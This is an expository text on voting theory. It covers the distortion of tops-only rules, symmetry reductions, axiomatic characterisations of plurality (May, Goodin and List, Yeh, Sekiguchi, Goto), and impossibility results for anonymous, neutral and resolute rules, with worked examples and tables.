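An example with five voters and five alternatives shows where the bound comes from. Alternative *a* and voter 1 are at the centre of a star with four arms. The other four voters are on separate arms, one unit from the centre, and the other four alternatives are at the ends of the arms, two units from the centre. Each voter on an arm is equally close to *a* and to the alternative at the end of that arm, so we may suppose that they rank the alternative at the end first. Then each alternative is ranked first by one voter.

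The total distance from the voters is 4 to *a* and 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 to each other alternative. Distortion does not depend on names, so averaging lets us assume that the rule is anonymous and neutral. A tops-only rule of this kind must elect each alternative with probability 1/5. The expected total is (4 + 4 × 12)/5 = 10.4, which is 3 − 2/5 = 2.6 times the best possible total. The second choices would have identified *a* as the best alternative, because all four voters on the arms rank *a* second.

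With full rankings, lottery rules do better. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best upper bound is 2.1248, and no rule can get below 2.11264. Making a rule tops-only therefore involves some loss, because 3 − 2/*m* exceeds 2.1248 when there are three or more alternatives. Still, first choices are not an unusually poor summary by this measure, since rules that use all the pairwise vote totals and nothing else can guarantee only 3.

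As the number of alternatives *m* grows, the guarantee of the uniform random dictatorship shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen propose a strategy-proof rule that picks a random alternative with probability 3/4, and otherwise draws a voter and elects one of that voter's top √*m* alternatives, rounded down, at random. It guarantees at least 0.37/*m*³ᐟ⁴, which is much larger when there are many alternatives. A theorem about the best lottery rule can therefore assume anonymity and neutrality under a symmetric criterion, but assuming tops-onlyness needs a separate justification.

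### Checking a reduction

A proof that replaces a profile with a relabelled one must apply the same relabelling to the winner. Suppose three voters use plurality and the count vector is (2, 1, 0), so *a* wins. If one of *a*'s supporters switches to *b*, the count vector becomes (1, 2, 0), which has the same sorted type. The renaming that sorts the new counts swaps *a* and *b*, and undoing it makes *b* the winner. Someone who records only that *a* wins for type (2, 1, 0) may wrongly conclude that the switch had no effect.

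Every other hypothesis must also still hold after the relabelling. Unanimity, Pareto efficiency and strategy-proofness do, because their definitions refer to no particular voter or alternative. "Alternative *a* is the status quo" no longer holds after a renaming that moves *a*, and "voter 1 breaks ties" no longer holds after an exchange that moves voter 1.

If the domain is restricted, a proof that renames alternatives must also check that the renamed ballots are still in the domain. In the firehouse example, swapping the names of the low and middling budgets turns the ballot high–middling–low into high–low–middling, which is not single-peaked. Swapping low and high keeps every ballot single-peaked, so a proof can still use that renaming.

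Eğecioğlu and Giritligil suggest a weaker form of neutrality that treats candidates alike only within each of two parties. With ten voters and two candidates from each party, this reduces the 286 count vectors to 91 groups, compared with 23 under full neutrality. A rule that favours one party may satisfy the weaker condition, so the proof covers more rules but requires checking more cases.

Replacing lower rankings requires the most care because it may change facts about the lower alternatives, even though it leaves the outcome of a tops-only rule unchanged. If a proof begins with "every voter ranks *b* above *c*", this may no longer be true after the replacement.

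### Symmetry classes in a computer search

Brandl and colleagues used a computer to carry out a reduction of this kind for lottery rules that use full rankings with ties. They proved that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral lottery rule is both efficient and strategy-proof. Their version of strategy-proofness is weak because it forbids only false rankings that would raise the voter's expected utility under every assignment of utilities that fits their true ranking. Efficiency means that no other lottery would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone under all utilities that fit the voters' rankings.

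The first step is to show that the case of four voters and four alternatives is enough. If a suitable rule existed for a larger election, we could use it to get a rule for the smaller one by adding alternatives that all the original voters like least and voters who are indifferent among all the alternatives. Efficient lotteries would never pick an added alternative.

Four alternatives can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, so four voters have 75⁴ = 31,640,625 possible profiles. To account for anonymity, Brandl and colleagues recorded only how many voters hold each ranking. They then applied all 24 renamings of the alternatives to each tally and kept the version that comes first in a fixed order. This left 60,865 representative profiles, about one for every 520 original ones.

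The program stored four unknown probabilities for each representative, one for each alternative. When a voter changes their ballot, the new profile is usually not a representative, so the program found a renaming that turned that profile into a representative. It then used the renaming to match the stored probabilities to the right alternatives before comparing outcomes.

They also included the lottery version of the rule for equal-count groups. If a renaming leaves a tally unchanged but moves *x* to *y*, then *x* and *y* must have the same probability. In their four-voter example above, swapping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* at the same time exchanges voter 1's ranking with voter 2's, and voter 3's with voter 4's. So *a* and *b* must be equally likely, and so must *c* and *d*.

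Even 60,865 profiles were too many for the solver, which had to handle equations and inequalities about probabilities as well as logical conditions. Brandl and colleagues therefore started from that four-voter example and considered only profiles reachable from it by a few small changes to voters' rankings. The solver found a contradiction on this smaller set within minutes.

| Stage | Profiles |
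|---|---|
| All profiles | 31,640,625 |
| Representatives under anonymity and neutrality | 60,865 |
| Representatives in the final proof | 47 |

The final contradiction uses 94 conditions on those 47 profiles, not counting the requirement that probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1. Brandl and colleagues translated it into a proof of about 400 lines for Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step, and also used Isabelle to verify the symmetry reduction. None of the related proofs in their comparison needed more than 13 representative profiles.

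The theorem assumes neutrality, and Brandl and colleagues left open whether it holds without that assumption. Averaging over renamings does not settle the question, because an average of efficient rules may be inefficient, as happens with serial dictatorships.

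## Plurality rule: what remains when support must count

A rule can be anonymous, neutral and tops-only and still count first places against an alternative. With three voters and three alternatives, 21 set-valued rules satisfy all three axioms, and one of them elects the alternatives that nobody ranks first. A fourth condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if a winning or tied alternative gains support and nothing else changes, it becomes the only winner. Of the 21 rules, only plurality, with ties allowed, meets this condition.

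### May's theorem for two alternatives

In 1952, Kenneth May studied votes between two alternatives, *a* and *b*, in which each voter supports one or abstains. Simple majority rule elects the alternative with more votes and declares a tie if the numbers are equal. May proved that it is the only rule that gives an outcome for every combination of votes (universal domain) and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive.

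Anonymity lets the proof work with vote totals. When the vote is 4 to 4, swapping the alternatives' names leaves the totals unchanged, so both alternatives win. Suppose *a* leads by 5 votes to 3, but *b* wins or ties. By neutrality, *a* wins or ties when *b* leads by 5 to 3. If two of *b*'s five supporters then switch to *a*, *a* leads by 5 to 3, and positive responsiveness makes *a* the only winner. This contradicts the assumption that *b* wins or ties with that vote. The same argument works for any lead.

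Positive responsiveness also excludes some rules under which gaining votes never hurts an alternative. For example, the symmetric three-fifths rule gives a tie at 55–45 and still gives a tie at 56–44, although one alternative has gained a vote. So May's theorem is a reason to prefer simple majority to such a rule only for someone who thinks a single vote should break any tie.

Grossi also gives a version for resolute rules that uses a weaker condition, monotonicity, which requires that a winner still wins after gaining support. For a resolute rule, this is as strong as positive responsiveness because there is always only one winner. The resolute version needs an odd number of voters who all take part, since an anonymous and neutral rule cannot pick one winner from an even split.

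May's theorem became a standard argument for majority rule. According to Goodin and List, Robert Dahl made it the second of his four justifications, and other democratic theorists refer to it constantly, often without mentioning that it covers only two options. One way to extend the theorem to more options is to hold a separate majority vote on each pair, but the results may form a cycle. The philosopher Mathias Risse doubted that any generalisation could keep May's assumptions as elementary as they are.

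### The extension to one-name ballots

In their 2006 theorem, Goodin and List kept the assumptions but changed the ballot. Each voter names one alternative, out of any number, or abstains. Plurality is then the only rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness.

Formally, when there are more than two alternatives, an alternative *x* "gains support" if one or more voters switch to it from another alternative *y* and all other votes stay the same. If *x* was already among the winners, it must now win alone. Plurality satisfies this condition because *x* already had at least as many votes as any rival, and the switch increases its total without adding to any rival's.

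For the converse, take any rule that satisfies the four conditions.

1. By anonymity, the outcome depends only on the count vector *c*.
2. Suppose *x* wins at *c* although *y* has *d* more votes. Let σ swap *x* and *y*. By neutrality, *y* wins at σ*c*, where it has the smaller of the two totals.
3. Starting from σ*c*, let *d* voters switch from *x* to *y*. This restores the original count vector *c*, and positive responsiveness makes *y* the only winner there. But *x* wins at *c*, so we have a contradiction.

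An alternative therefore never wins if another has more votes. Some alternative must win, so at least one with the most votes does. Alternatives with equal numbers of votes win or lose together, so all those with the most votes win, which is the plurality rule.

In the five-voter example, the count vector is (3, 2, 0). If *b* won there, *a* would win at (2, 3, 0). If one voter then switched from *b* to *a*, the count vector would again be (3, 2, 0), but *a* would be the only winner.

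The formal condition covers voters who switch between alternatives, but not abstainers who start to vote. That case isn't necessary for the proof, which only involves comparisons between elections with the same turnout.

For three voters and three alternatives there is a shorter argument, which starts from the tie that neutrality forces.

| Sorted type | Choices under the three axioms | Reason | Choices left |
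|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | all three must tie | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 7 | *c*'s supporter switches to *a*, which was tied | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 3 | *b*'s supporter also switches to *a*, which was winning | 1 |

Only one of the 21 rules remains. The shortcut starts from an equal division of voters among the alternatives, which is impossible with five voters and three alternatives, but the swap argument still reduces the 1,323 rules in that case to one. It also reduces the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ rules for ten voters and four alternatives to one.

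### Full rankings and the choice of monotonicity condition

When voters submit full rankings instead of naming one candidate, an axiom is needed to exclude their lower choices. Kelly and Qi (2016) characterize plurality rule by anonymity, neutrality, tops-onlyness and a monotonicity condition in *Characterizing plurality rule on a fixed population*. Ozkes and Sanver (2024) cite this result in *Axiomatization of plurality refinements*, which is about rules that choose among plurality's tied winners. Tops-onlyness and anonymity reduce each profile to its count vector, so the swap argument applies as before.

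The monotonicity condition must be neither too weak nor too strong. If we require only that a winner still wins after gaining first places, the rule that always declares all alternatives tied satisfies the condition. With three voters and three alternatives, four other rules also satisfy it, and all five return a three-way tie when the counts are (1, 1, 1).

| Winners at (3, 0, 0) | Winners at (2, 1, 0) | Description |
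|---|---|---|
| the shared top | the alternative with two | plurality |
| the shared top | those with two and one | everyone with a first place |
| the shared top | all three | the shared top if there is one, otherwise everyone |
| all three | those with two and one | everyone except a sole last-placed alternative |
| all three | all three | everyone, always |

Under this weak condition, the swap argument proves only that if an alternative wins, so does every alternative with more first places. The plurality winners therefore always win, but others may win with them. Sato's theorem similarly shows that if a rule needs the fewest possible messages and is anonymous, neutral, monotonic and Pareto-efficient, its winners always include the plurality winners. Only the first two rules in the table are Pareto-efficient, because every voter may rank an alternative with no first places below the same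 other alternative.

A condition can also be too strong for plurality. Endriss and Fioravanti describe monotonicity as requiring that a winner become the only winner if one voter improves its position. Taken literally, this covers any improvement. Suppose two voters have the rankings *abc* and *bca*, so that *a* and *b* tie under plurality. If the second voter changes to *bac*, *a* rises from third place to second, but plurality still returns a tie. No tops-only rule can break a tie in response to such a change. Plurality does satisfy a weaker condition, which requires that a winner become the only winner if it moves up to first place on one or more ballots and the other alternatives stay in the same order.

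### Dropping one axiom at a time

Each condition is necessary. For three voters and three alternatives, the following rules satisfy all the conditions except the one in the first column.

| Condition dropped | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | elect whoever has more than half of the first places, otherwise give no outcome | no outcome at (1, 1, 1) |
| Anonymity | plurality with two votes for voter 1 and one for each other voter | tops *a*, *b*, *b* give a tie between *a* and *b*, but tops *b*, *a*, *b* elect *b* |
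| Neutrality | plurality, ties broken alphabetically | *a* wins at (1, 1, 1), and wins again after *a* and *b* swap names |
| Tops-onlyness | Borda's rule with ties | *abc*, *abc*, *bca* give a tie between *a* and *b*, but *abc*, *abc*, *bac* elect *a* |
| Positive responsiveness | everyone always wins | *a* gains a first place and the tie remains |

Borda's rule is positively responsive because a winner that moves up to first place gains at least one point and no rival gains any. One-name ballots have no lower rankings to ignore, so the fourth row doesn't apply to them.

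If nobody can abstain, even a dictatorship satisfies every condition except anonymity. If the dictator abstains, neutrality requires a tie among all alternatives. Another voter's switch should then break the tie, but under a dictatorship it has no effect.

### Merging electorates

The theorems so far apply to a fixed number of voters. Other theorems cover rules for any number of voters and replace positive responsiveness with reinforcement, which requires that when two groups with winners in common merge, the combined group elects exactly those common winners.

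Chun-Hsien Yeh proved in 2008 that plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, Pareto efficiency and tops-onlyness. According to Gassi and Steffen, none of the five axioms follows from the others. Sekiguchi (2012), in *A characterization of the plurality rule*, replaced efficiency with faithfulness, which requires that a lone voter's top be the only winner. Faithfulness is weaker than efficiency, because with a lone voter the top Pareto-dominates every other alternative.

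Sekiguchi's theorem has a short proof in terms of count vectors. The first step is to show that if each alternative in a group has one first place and the others have none, the winners are exactly the alternatives in that group. If *c* won or tied at (1, 1, 0), we could add a voter who ranks *c* first. That voter alone elects only *c*, so reinforcement would make *c* the only winner of the combined election. But the combined counts are (1, 1, 1), where all three must tie. So *c* loses at (1, 1, 0), and *a* and *b*, which have equal counts, both win. The same argument works for a group of any size.

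The second step divides an electorate into layers. The first layer contains one supporter of each alternative that has any supporters, the second contains one supporter of each alternative that has at least two, and so on.

| Layer of (3, 2, 0) | Counts | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | *a* and *b* |
| Second | (1, 1, 0) | *a* and *b* |
| Third | (1, 0, 0) | *a* |

Only *a* wins in all three layers, so by reinforcement it is the only winner of the whole election. In general, the winners in each layer include the winners in the next, so the overall winners are those in the last layer, which are the alternatives with the most first places.

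Bubboloni and Gori (2022), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, reach the same theorem by a more general route that shows what faithfulness adds. For one-name ballots, only three rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement (which they call consistency). One elects the alternatives with the most first places, another elects those with the fewest, and the third always elects every alternative. The three rules already differ when there is a single voter, and faithfulness selects the first. Reinforcement therefore excludes most of the other rules, even though it does not require that support help an alternative.

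Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, gives an anonymous, neutral, tops-only and faithful rule that shows why reinforcement is necessary. The rule uses plurality when the number of voters is odd and elects every alternative with at least one first place when the number is even. Two groups of three voters with the counts (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) each elect *a* alone, but when they are combined the counts are (4, 1, 1) and all three alternatives win.

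Reinforcement is attractive when districts actually merge their votes. The case for it is weaker for a committee that always has nine members, because the axiom restricts the committee's decisions only by relating them to those of hypothetical committees of other sizes. Reinforcement also conflicts with electing the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one, as Brandt and colleagues proved with nine voters.

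### Clones and other routes to tops-onlyness

Some characterisations of plurality rule don't assume tops-onlyness. In *A simple characterization of plurality rule* (1996), Ching lets both the set of candidates and the set of voters vary. Ching's axioms are anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and independence of dominated candidates. The last requires that removing a Pareto-dominated candidate never changes the winners. Jeffrey Richelson proved a similar theorem in 1978 with an additional continuity axiom, which Ching showed to be unnecessary.

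Goto weakens Ching's last axiom to 1-clone invariance, which requires the winners to stay the same when a new alternative *x*′ is added and every voter ranks it immediately below *x*. Ching's axiom implies this condition because *x* dominates *x*′. Plurality is still the only rule that satisfies 1-clone invariance together with anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement.

The result sounds odd because theorists often cite plurality as a rule under which clones can change the winner. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), 62 voters prefer *a* to *b* and 38 prefer *b* to *a*. A similar candidate *a*₂ then enters and takes 34 of *a*'s first places, leaving totals of 28 for *a*, 34 for *a*₂ and 38 for *b*, so *b* wins. Goto's condition doesn't cover this case. If every voter ranked *a*₂ directly below *a*, the totals would be 62, 0 and 38, and *a* would still win.

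Borda's rule fails even this mild test. With only two alternatives, *a* beats *b* by 62 to 38. If a clone *b*₂ then enters directly below *b* on all 100 ballots, *b* wins with 138 points, against 124 for *a* and 38 for *b*₂, because the clone comes between *b* and *a* on 38 ballots.

Goto's proof begins with a theorem of Peyton Young. Anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement imply that a rule gives points for each position in a ranking, possibly with further sets of points to break ties. Take two voters with the rankings *ab* and *ba*, so that *a* and *b* tie. After a clone *a*′ enters below *a*, the ballots are *aa*′*b* and *baa*′. If the three positions earn *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ points, the totals are:

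| Alternative | Points |
|---|---|
| *a* | *s*₁ + *s*₂ |
| *b* | *s*₁ + *s*₃ |
| *a*′ | *s*₂ + *s*₃ |

The original alternatives must still tie, so *s*₂ = *s*₃. The clone must lose, so *s*₁ > *s*₃. Second and third place therefore earn the same score and first place earns more, which is plurality rule. With more alternatives, Goto uses a cycle of ballots in which each alternative appears equally often in every position, and the same comparison implies that all positions below the first earn equal scores.

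Tops-onlyness is now derived rather than assumed, but the condition behind it gives little protection in practice, because voters will seldom agree on which of two candidates from the same party is better, even though the two are clones in a loose sense. Goto also studies clones that split voters who share a ranking, with a fraction *p* placing the clone below the original and the rest placing it above. The requirement here is only that the same original alternatives keep winning. If *p* lies strictly between 0 and 1 and there can be four or more alternatives, the only points-based rule that meets this requirement is the one that always declares all alternatives tied.

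Strategy-proofness can also help single out plurality on a restricted domain. Campbell and Kelly, in *A Strategy‐Proofness Characterization of Plurality Rule*, consider only profiles in which one alternative has more first places than any other. With at least four voters and four alternatives, plurality is the only resolute rule on this domain that is strategy-proof, is not a dictatorship and lets every alternative win at some profile. They assume neither anonymity nor neutrality.

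Plurality is strategy-proof on this domain because a voter whose favourite is losing can add only one first place to another losing alternative. That can at most produce a tie with the leader, and the domain excludes profiles with such ties. The theorem therefore does not cover the close elections in which a voter under plurality has most reason to abandon a favourite.

### What the theorems justify

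Goodin and List take the one-name ballot as given in their defence of plurality, partly for practical reasons. Countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada use this ballot for legislative elections, and replacing it would change the rules for millions of voters, whereas a new counting method would change them for perhaps a few hundred officials.

The restriction to one-name ballots matters because May's conditions justify less when there are more than two alternatives. With two, a voter's choice reveals the full ranking, so a majority of those who vote prefer the winner to its rival. With three, the plurality winner may lose a pairwise majority vote to each of the others, as in the example of 21 voters, and one-name ballots cannot reveal this. Goodin and List accept that such ballots hide majority cycles without solving them. Their theorem settles how to count one-name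 ballots, but few people propose counting them any other way, and the main dispute is over which ballot to use.

Goodin and List show that the ballot matters by letting voters approve as many alternatives as they like. Approval voting, which elects the alternative with the most approvals, satisfies May's conditions, but other rules now do too. If two voters approve only *a* and three approve both *b* and *c*, approval voting gives a tie between *b* and *c*, with three approvals each. A variant that divides each voter's single vote equally among the approved alternatives elects *a*, which gets 2 votes while *b* and *c* get 1.5 each.

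To exclude the variant, Goodin and List strengthen anonymity. Each voter in effect submits a separate slip for each alternative, officials shuffle the slips for each alternative separately, and the outcome must not depend on which slips came from the same voter. Approval voting meets this requirement, but the variant does not, because its outcome depends on how many alternatives each voter approved. With one-name ballots, the stronger condition is equivalent to ordinary anonymity.

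If voters submit rankings, May's theorem can also lead to a rule other than plurality. Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit's *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2026) axiomatises Minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Minimax always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. So May's theorem alone gives no reason to prefer plurality to such a rule when ballots contain more than one name.

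The theorems of Kelly and Qi, Yeh, and Sekiguchi apply to full rankings, but they assume tops-onlyness, which critics of plurality dispute. Borda's rule also satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and faithfulness. Young proved that it is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation, which requires that all the alternatives win if every pairwise comparison is a tie.

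Plurality and Borda's rule give different results when two voters have the rankings *abc* and *cba*. The voters rank every pair of alternatives in opposite orders, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. Borda's rule produces that tie, with 2 points for each alternative. Plurality elects *a* and *c* and rejects *b*, which is second on both ballots. Someone who thinks *b* should lose here has a reason to reject cancellation, but the plurality theorems themselves provide no such reason.

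## Why a single winner is often impossible

Plurality satisfies anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness only because it may return a tie. Many decisions need exactly one winner, and anonymity and neutrality alone can make that impossible.

Suppose two voters choose between *a* and *b*, their ballots are *ab* and *ba*, and a resolute rule elects *a*. Swapping the two names on both ballots gives *ba* and *ab*, so neutrality requires *b* to win. But the new profile is the old one with the voters' ballots exchanged, so anonymity requires *a* to win. The same contradiction arises if the rule elects *b*. Grossi uses this case to introduce impossibility theorems, and Xia calls it the ANR impossibility, for anonymity, neutrality and resolvability. The argument extends to any even number of voters who split equally between two alternatives.

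### Who can win alone

With more voters and alternatives, the contradiction depends on which renamings leave the tally unchanged. If such a renaming moves *x* to *y*, then *x* can't be the only winner, because neutrality would make *y* the winner of a profile with the same tally. An alternative can therefore win alone only if no such renaming moves it. Xia calls these alternatives fixed points.

If some profile has no fixed point, no resolute rule is both anonymous and neutral. The Condorcet cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab* is such a profile, because renaming *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* preserves the tally of rankings but moves all three alternatives.

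If every profile has a fixed point, a suitable rule exists. We can construct one by sorting the profiles into groups that differ only by exchanges of ballots and renamings, then picking one profile from each group and electing one of its fixed points. Anonymity and neutrality then determine the winner at every other profile in the group without conflict.

Two voters and three alternatives are few enough to list every case. Let one ballot be *abc*.

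| Other ballot | Swap that preserves the tally | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| *abc* | none | *a*, *b* or *c* |
| *acb* | *b* and *c* | *a* |
| *bac* | *a* and *b* | *c* |
| *cba* | *a* and *c* | *b* |
| *bca* or *cab* | none | *a*, *b* or *c* |

Every row has a possible winner, so an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists for two voters and three alternatives, although none exists for two voters and two alternatives. One such rule elects the alternative that has the same position on both ballots (the highest one if the ballots are identical), or the Borda winner if there is no such alternative. But in the third row, where the ballots are *abc* and *bac*, any such rule must elect *c*, which both voters rank last.

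### Moulin's two conditions

The economist Hervé Moulin showed that when voters submit full rankings, no anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists if and only if the number of alternatives *m* is a sum of divisors greater than 1 of the number of voters *n*. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.

Six voters and five alternatives show why such a sum is fatal. Both 2 and 3 divide 6, and 2 + 3 = 5. Consider the renaming that swaps *a* and *b* and moves *c* to *d*, *d* to *e* and *e* to *c*. Applying it repeatedly to *abcde* gives six ballots before it returns to the start:

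*abcde*, *badec*, *abecd*, *bacde*, *abdec*, *baecd*.

If equal numbers of voters cast each of these ballots, the renaming turns each ballot into the next, so the tally stays the same. But every alternative moves, so none can win alone. The construction works for any such sum because the number of different ballots is the least common multiple of the divisors. That number divides *n*, so the voters can be split equally among the ballots.

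For the converse, suppose a tally has no fixed point, and let *g* be the number of renamings that preserve it, including the one that changes nothing. The rankings fall into sets whose members these renamings turn into one another. Each set contains *g* rankings, because every renaming except the one that changes nothing changes every ranking. All the rankings in a set have equally many voters, so *g* divides *n*. The alternatives fall into sets in the same way, and by the orbit-stabiliser theorem from group theory, the size of each of these sets divides *g* and therefore *n*. No set of alternatives has only one member, because that member would be a fixed point. The sizes of these sets add up to *m*, so *m* is a sum of divisors of *n* greater than 1.

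If *n* is a power of a prime *p*, a rule exists whenever *p* does not divide *m*. So five voters can choose among any number of alternatives that is not a multiple of 5. Ozkes and Sanver report that Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly showed that if *n* has at least two different prime factors, a rule exists for only finitely many values of *m*. With 15 voters those values are 2, 4 and 7, and with six voters there are none.

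Moulin also proved a stricter condition for rules that must be Pareto-efficient. Such a rule exists if and only if no prime up to *m* divides *n*, or equivalently, *n* and *m*! have no common factor greater than 1. Some papers quote this condition without mentioning efficiency, but it is not necessary if the rule may be inefficient. With two voters and three alternatives, 2 and 3! = 6 share the factor 2, yet the table above gives anonymous, neutral and resolute rules. All of them are inefficient because, when the ballots are *abc* and *bac*, they elect *c*, which both voters rank last.

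The confusion may come from a related theorem. Bubboloni and Gori proved that the same condition on *n* and *m*! determines whether an anonymous and neutral rule can return a strict ranking of all the alternatives, even if the rule need not be efficient. Any renaming that moves an alternative changes every strict ranking, so no such rule exists if a nontrivial renaming preserves some tally. A rule that only picks a winner can still elect an alternative that the renaming leaves in place, if there is one.

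The stricter condition is necessary because, if it fails, some *d* greater than 1 divides *n* and is at most *m*. The voters can then be split into *d* equal groups that rank the same *d* alternatives at the top, each group in a different rotation of one order, and all the others below them in the same order. An efficient rule must elect one of the top *d* alternatives. Rotating these alternatives on every ballot leaves the tally unchanged, so an anonymous rule must elect the same winner, but a neutral rule must elect a different one because the rotation moves every top alternative.

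Ozkes and Sanver use a rule they call iterative plurality to show that the condition is also sufficient. The rule deletes all alternatives except the plurality winners from the ballots, counts the first places again and repeats this until no more alternatives drop out. The *k* remaining alternatives are tied with *n*/*k* first places each, so *k* divides *n*. When no number from 2 to *m* divides *n*, exactly one alternative is left.

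Iterative plurality also returns only ties of sizes that every anonymous, neutral and efficient rule must sometimes return. These are the sizes that divide *n* and are at most *m*. With six voters and five alternatives, for example, iterative plurality sometimes elects two or three alternatives but never four or five.

If a rule doesn't have to be efficient, it may be able to always choose a single winner, but that winner will sometimes be very unpopular. Campbell and Kelly found that if *m* exceeds the smallest prime factor of *n*, any anonymous, neutral and resolute rule must sometimes elect an alternative that every voter ranks in the bottom half. For example, suppose two voters submit the ballots *abcde* and *badce*. Swapping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* turns each ballot into the other, so the winner must be an alternative that the swaps leave unchanged. Only *e* is unchanged, so *e*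 must win even though both voters rank it last.

### When only first choices count

A tops-only rule has less information for telling alternatives apart than a rule that uses full rankings. By the reduction, alternatives with equal counts of first choices win or lose together, so a single winner must have a count that no other alternative shares. Under anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness, a resolute rule (one that always picks a single winner) exists exactly when every possible count vector includes a count that only one alternative has.

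A count vector without such a group divides the *m* alternatives into groups of sizes *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on, all at least 2. If each member of group *j* has *p*ⱼ first places, then

*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … = *m* and *p*₁*k*₁ + *p*₂*k*₂ + … = *n*.

So no rule exists if and only if *n* can be written in this way with every *k*ⱼ at least 2 and every *p*ⱼ at least 0. This is Xia's theorem for ballots with one name. Xia compares the second equation to making change, where *n* is the amount and the group sizes are the coin values.

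With two alternatives, the only possible group size is 2, so a rule exists when *n* is odd. With three, the only possible size is 3, so *n* must not be a multiple of 3. Four alternatives can form one group of 4 or two groups of 2, so *n* must again be odd. Six alternatives can form groups of 6, 4 + 2, 3 + 3 or 2 + 2 + 2, so *n* must not be a multiple of 2 or 3.

With five alternatives, there can be a group of two and a group of three. Every whole number from 2 upwards is a sum of 2s and 3s, so the first places of two or more voters can always be shared equally within each group, and no rule exists. With seven or more alternatives, the same argument works with groups of 2, 3 and *m* − 5, where the last group gets no first places. Xia states the impossibility for *n* ≥ *m*²/2, but this construction covers every *n* ≥ 2.

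The following table compares these results with those for full rankings. For two or more voters, an anonymous and neutral resolute rule exists unless one of the listed numbers divides *n*.

| Alternatives | Full rankings | Full rankings, Pareto-efficient | Tops-only | Tops-only, Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 5, 6 | 2, 3, 5 | no rule | no rule |
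| 6 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | no rule |
| 7 | 6, 7, 10 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | no rule | no rule |

A tops-only rule is efficient exactly when it always elects some voter's top choice. The winner must then be alone in its group and have at least one first place, which gives the last column.

With two, three, four or six alternatives, a single winner is impossible for the same numbers of voters whether or not the rule must be tops-only. With five alternatives, tops-onlyness makes a large difference. Two voters with different tops produce the counts (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Every alternative shares its count with another, so a tops-only rule must return a tie. A rule that uses full rankings can pick a single winner, because 5 is not a sum of 2s. The lower choices always single out at least one alternative, though with *abcde* and *badce* it is only *e*, which both voters rank last.

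Letting voters list several names does not avoid the problem if they may also list just one. In New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, an example Xia uses, almost a million voters could rank up to five of 13 candidates. Each voter could have named only one candidate, which would have made groups of 2, 3 and 8 candidates possible, so no anonymous and neutral rule could have guaranteed a single winner.

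### What the remaining rules must elect

Meeting the arithmetic condition guarantees only that a resolute rule exists. Suppose there are five voters and six alternatives, and each voter ranks a different alternative first. The rule must treat these five alternatives alike, so only the sixth can win alone. A resolute rule must therefore elect the sixth, although nobody ranks it first, and even if all five voters rank it last.

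With five voters and three alternatives, only nine of the 1,323 set-valued rules are resolute.

| Sorted type | Possible single winners |
|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | the shared top |
| (4, 1, 0) | any of the three |
| (3, 2, 0) | any of the three |
| (3, 1, 1) | the alternative with three |
| (2, 2, 1) | the alternative with one |

All nine rules elect *c*, the least popular alternative, when the counts for *a*, *b* and *c* are (2, 2, 1). If one of *a*'s supporters then switches to *c*, the counts become (1, 2, 2) and *a* must win. So *c* gains a first place and then loses to the alternative that gave it up.

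With at least three alternatives and more than one voter, any resolute rule that satisfies the three axioms must sometimes let added support hurt a winner. If support never hurt a winner, the rule would be positively responsive and would therefore have to be plurality, as the previous section showed. But plurality ties at (*n*/2, *n*/2, 0, …) when *n* is even, and at ((*n* − 1)/2, (*n* − 1)/2, 1, 0, …) when *n* is odd. So with two or more voters, a resolute rule can satisfy the three axioms and this weak form of monotonicity only if there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

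Far more rules are possible when they can use full rankings. With five voters and three alternatives, renaming the alternatives always changes the tally of rankings, unless every name stays the same, because 5 and 3! have no common factor greater than 1. A rule can therefore pick any of three winners for each of the 42 groups of profiles, which gives 3⁴², or about 10²⁰, anonymous, neutral and resolute rules. Plurality with runoff is one of them. But familiar rules are seldom resolute without a further tie-break. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) shows that Borda's rule, Minimax and two other well-known rules always return a single winner only if there are two alternatives and an odd number of voters.

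### Ways out

Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, lists four ways to escape such impossibilities: accept ties, treat some participants differently, choose at random, or bring in outside information. If the rule is tops-only, another option is to start using the lower rankings. The following example applies these options when voter 1 ranks *c* first, voters 2 and 3 rank *a* first, and voters 4 and 5 rank *b* first.

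| Method | Outcome | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality with ties | *a* and *b* | a single winner |
| Plurality, ties broken by lot | *a* or *b*, with probability 1/2 each | a winner that the ballots determine |
| Plurality, ties broken alphabetically | *a* | neutrality |
| Plurality, ties broken by the first voter whose top is tied | *a* | anonymity |
| Plurality with runoff | the one voter 1 ranks higher | tops-onlyness |
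| One of the nine resolute rules | *c* | the principle that support never hurts |

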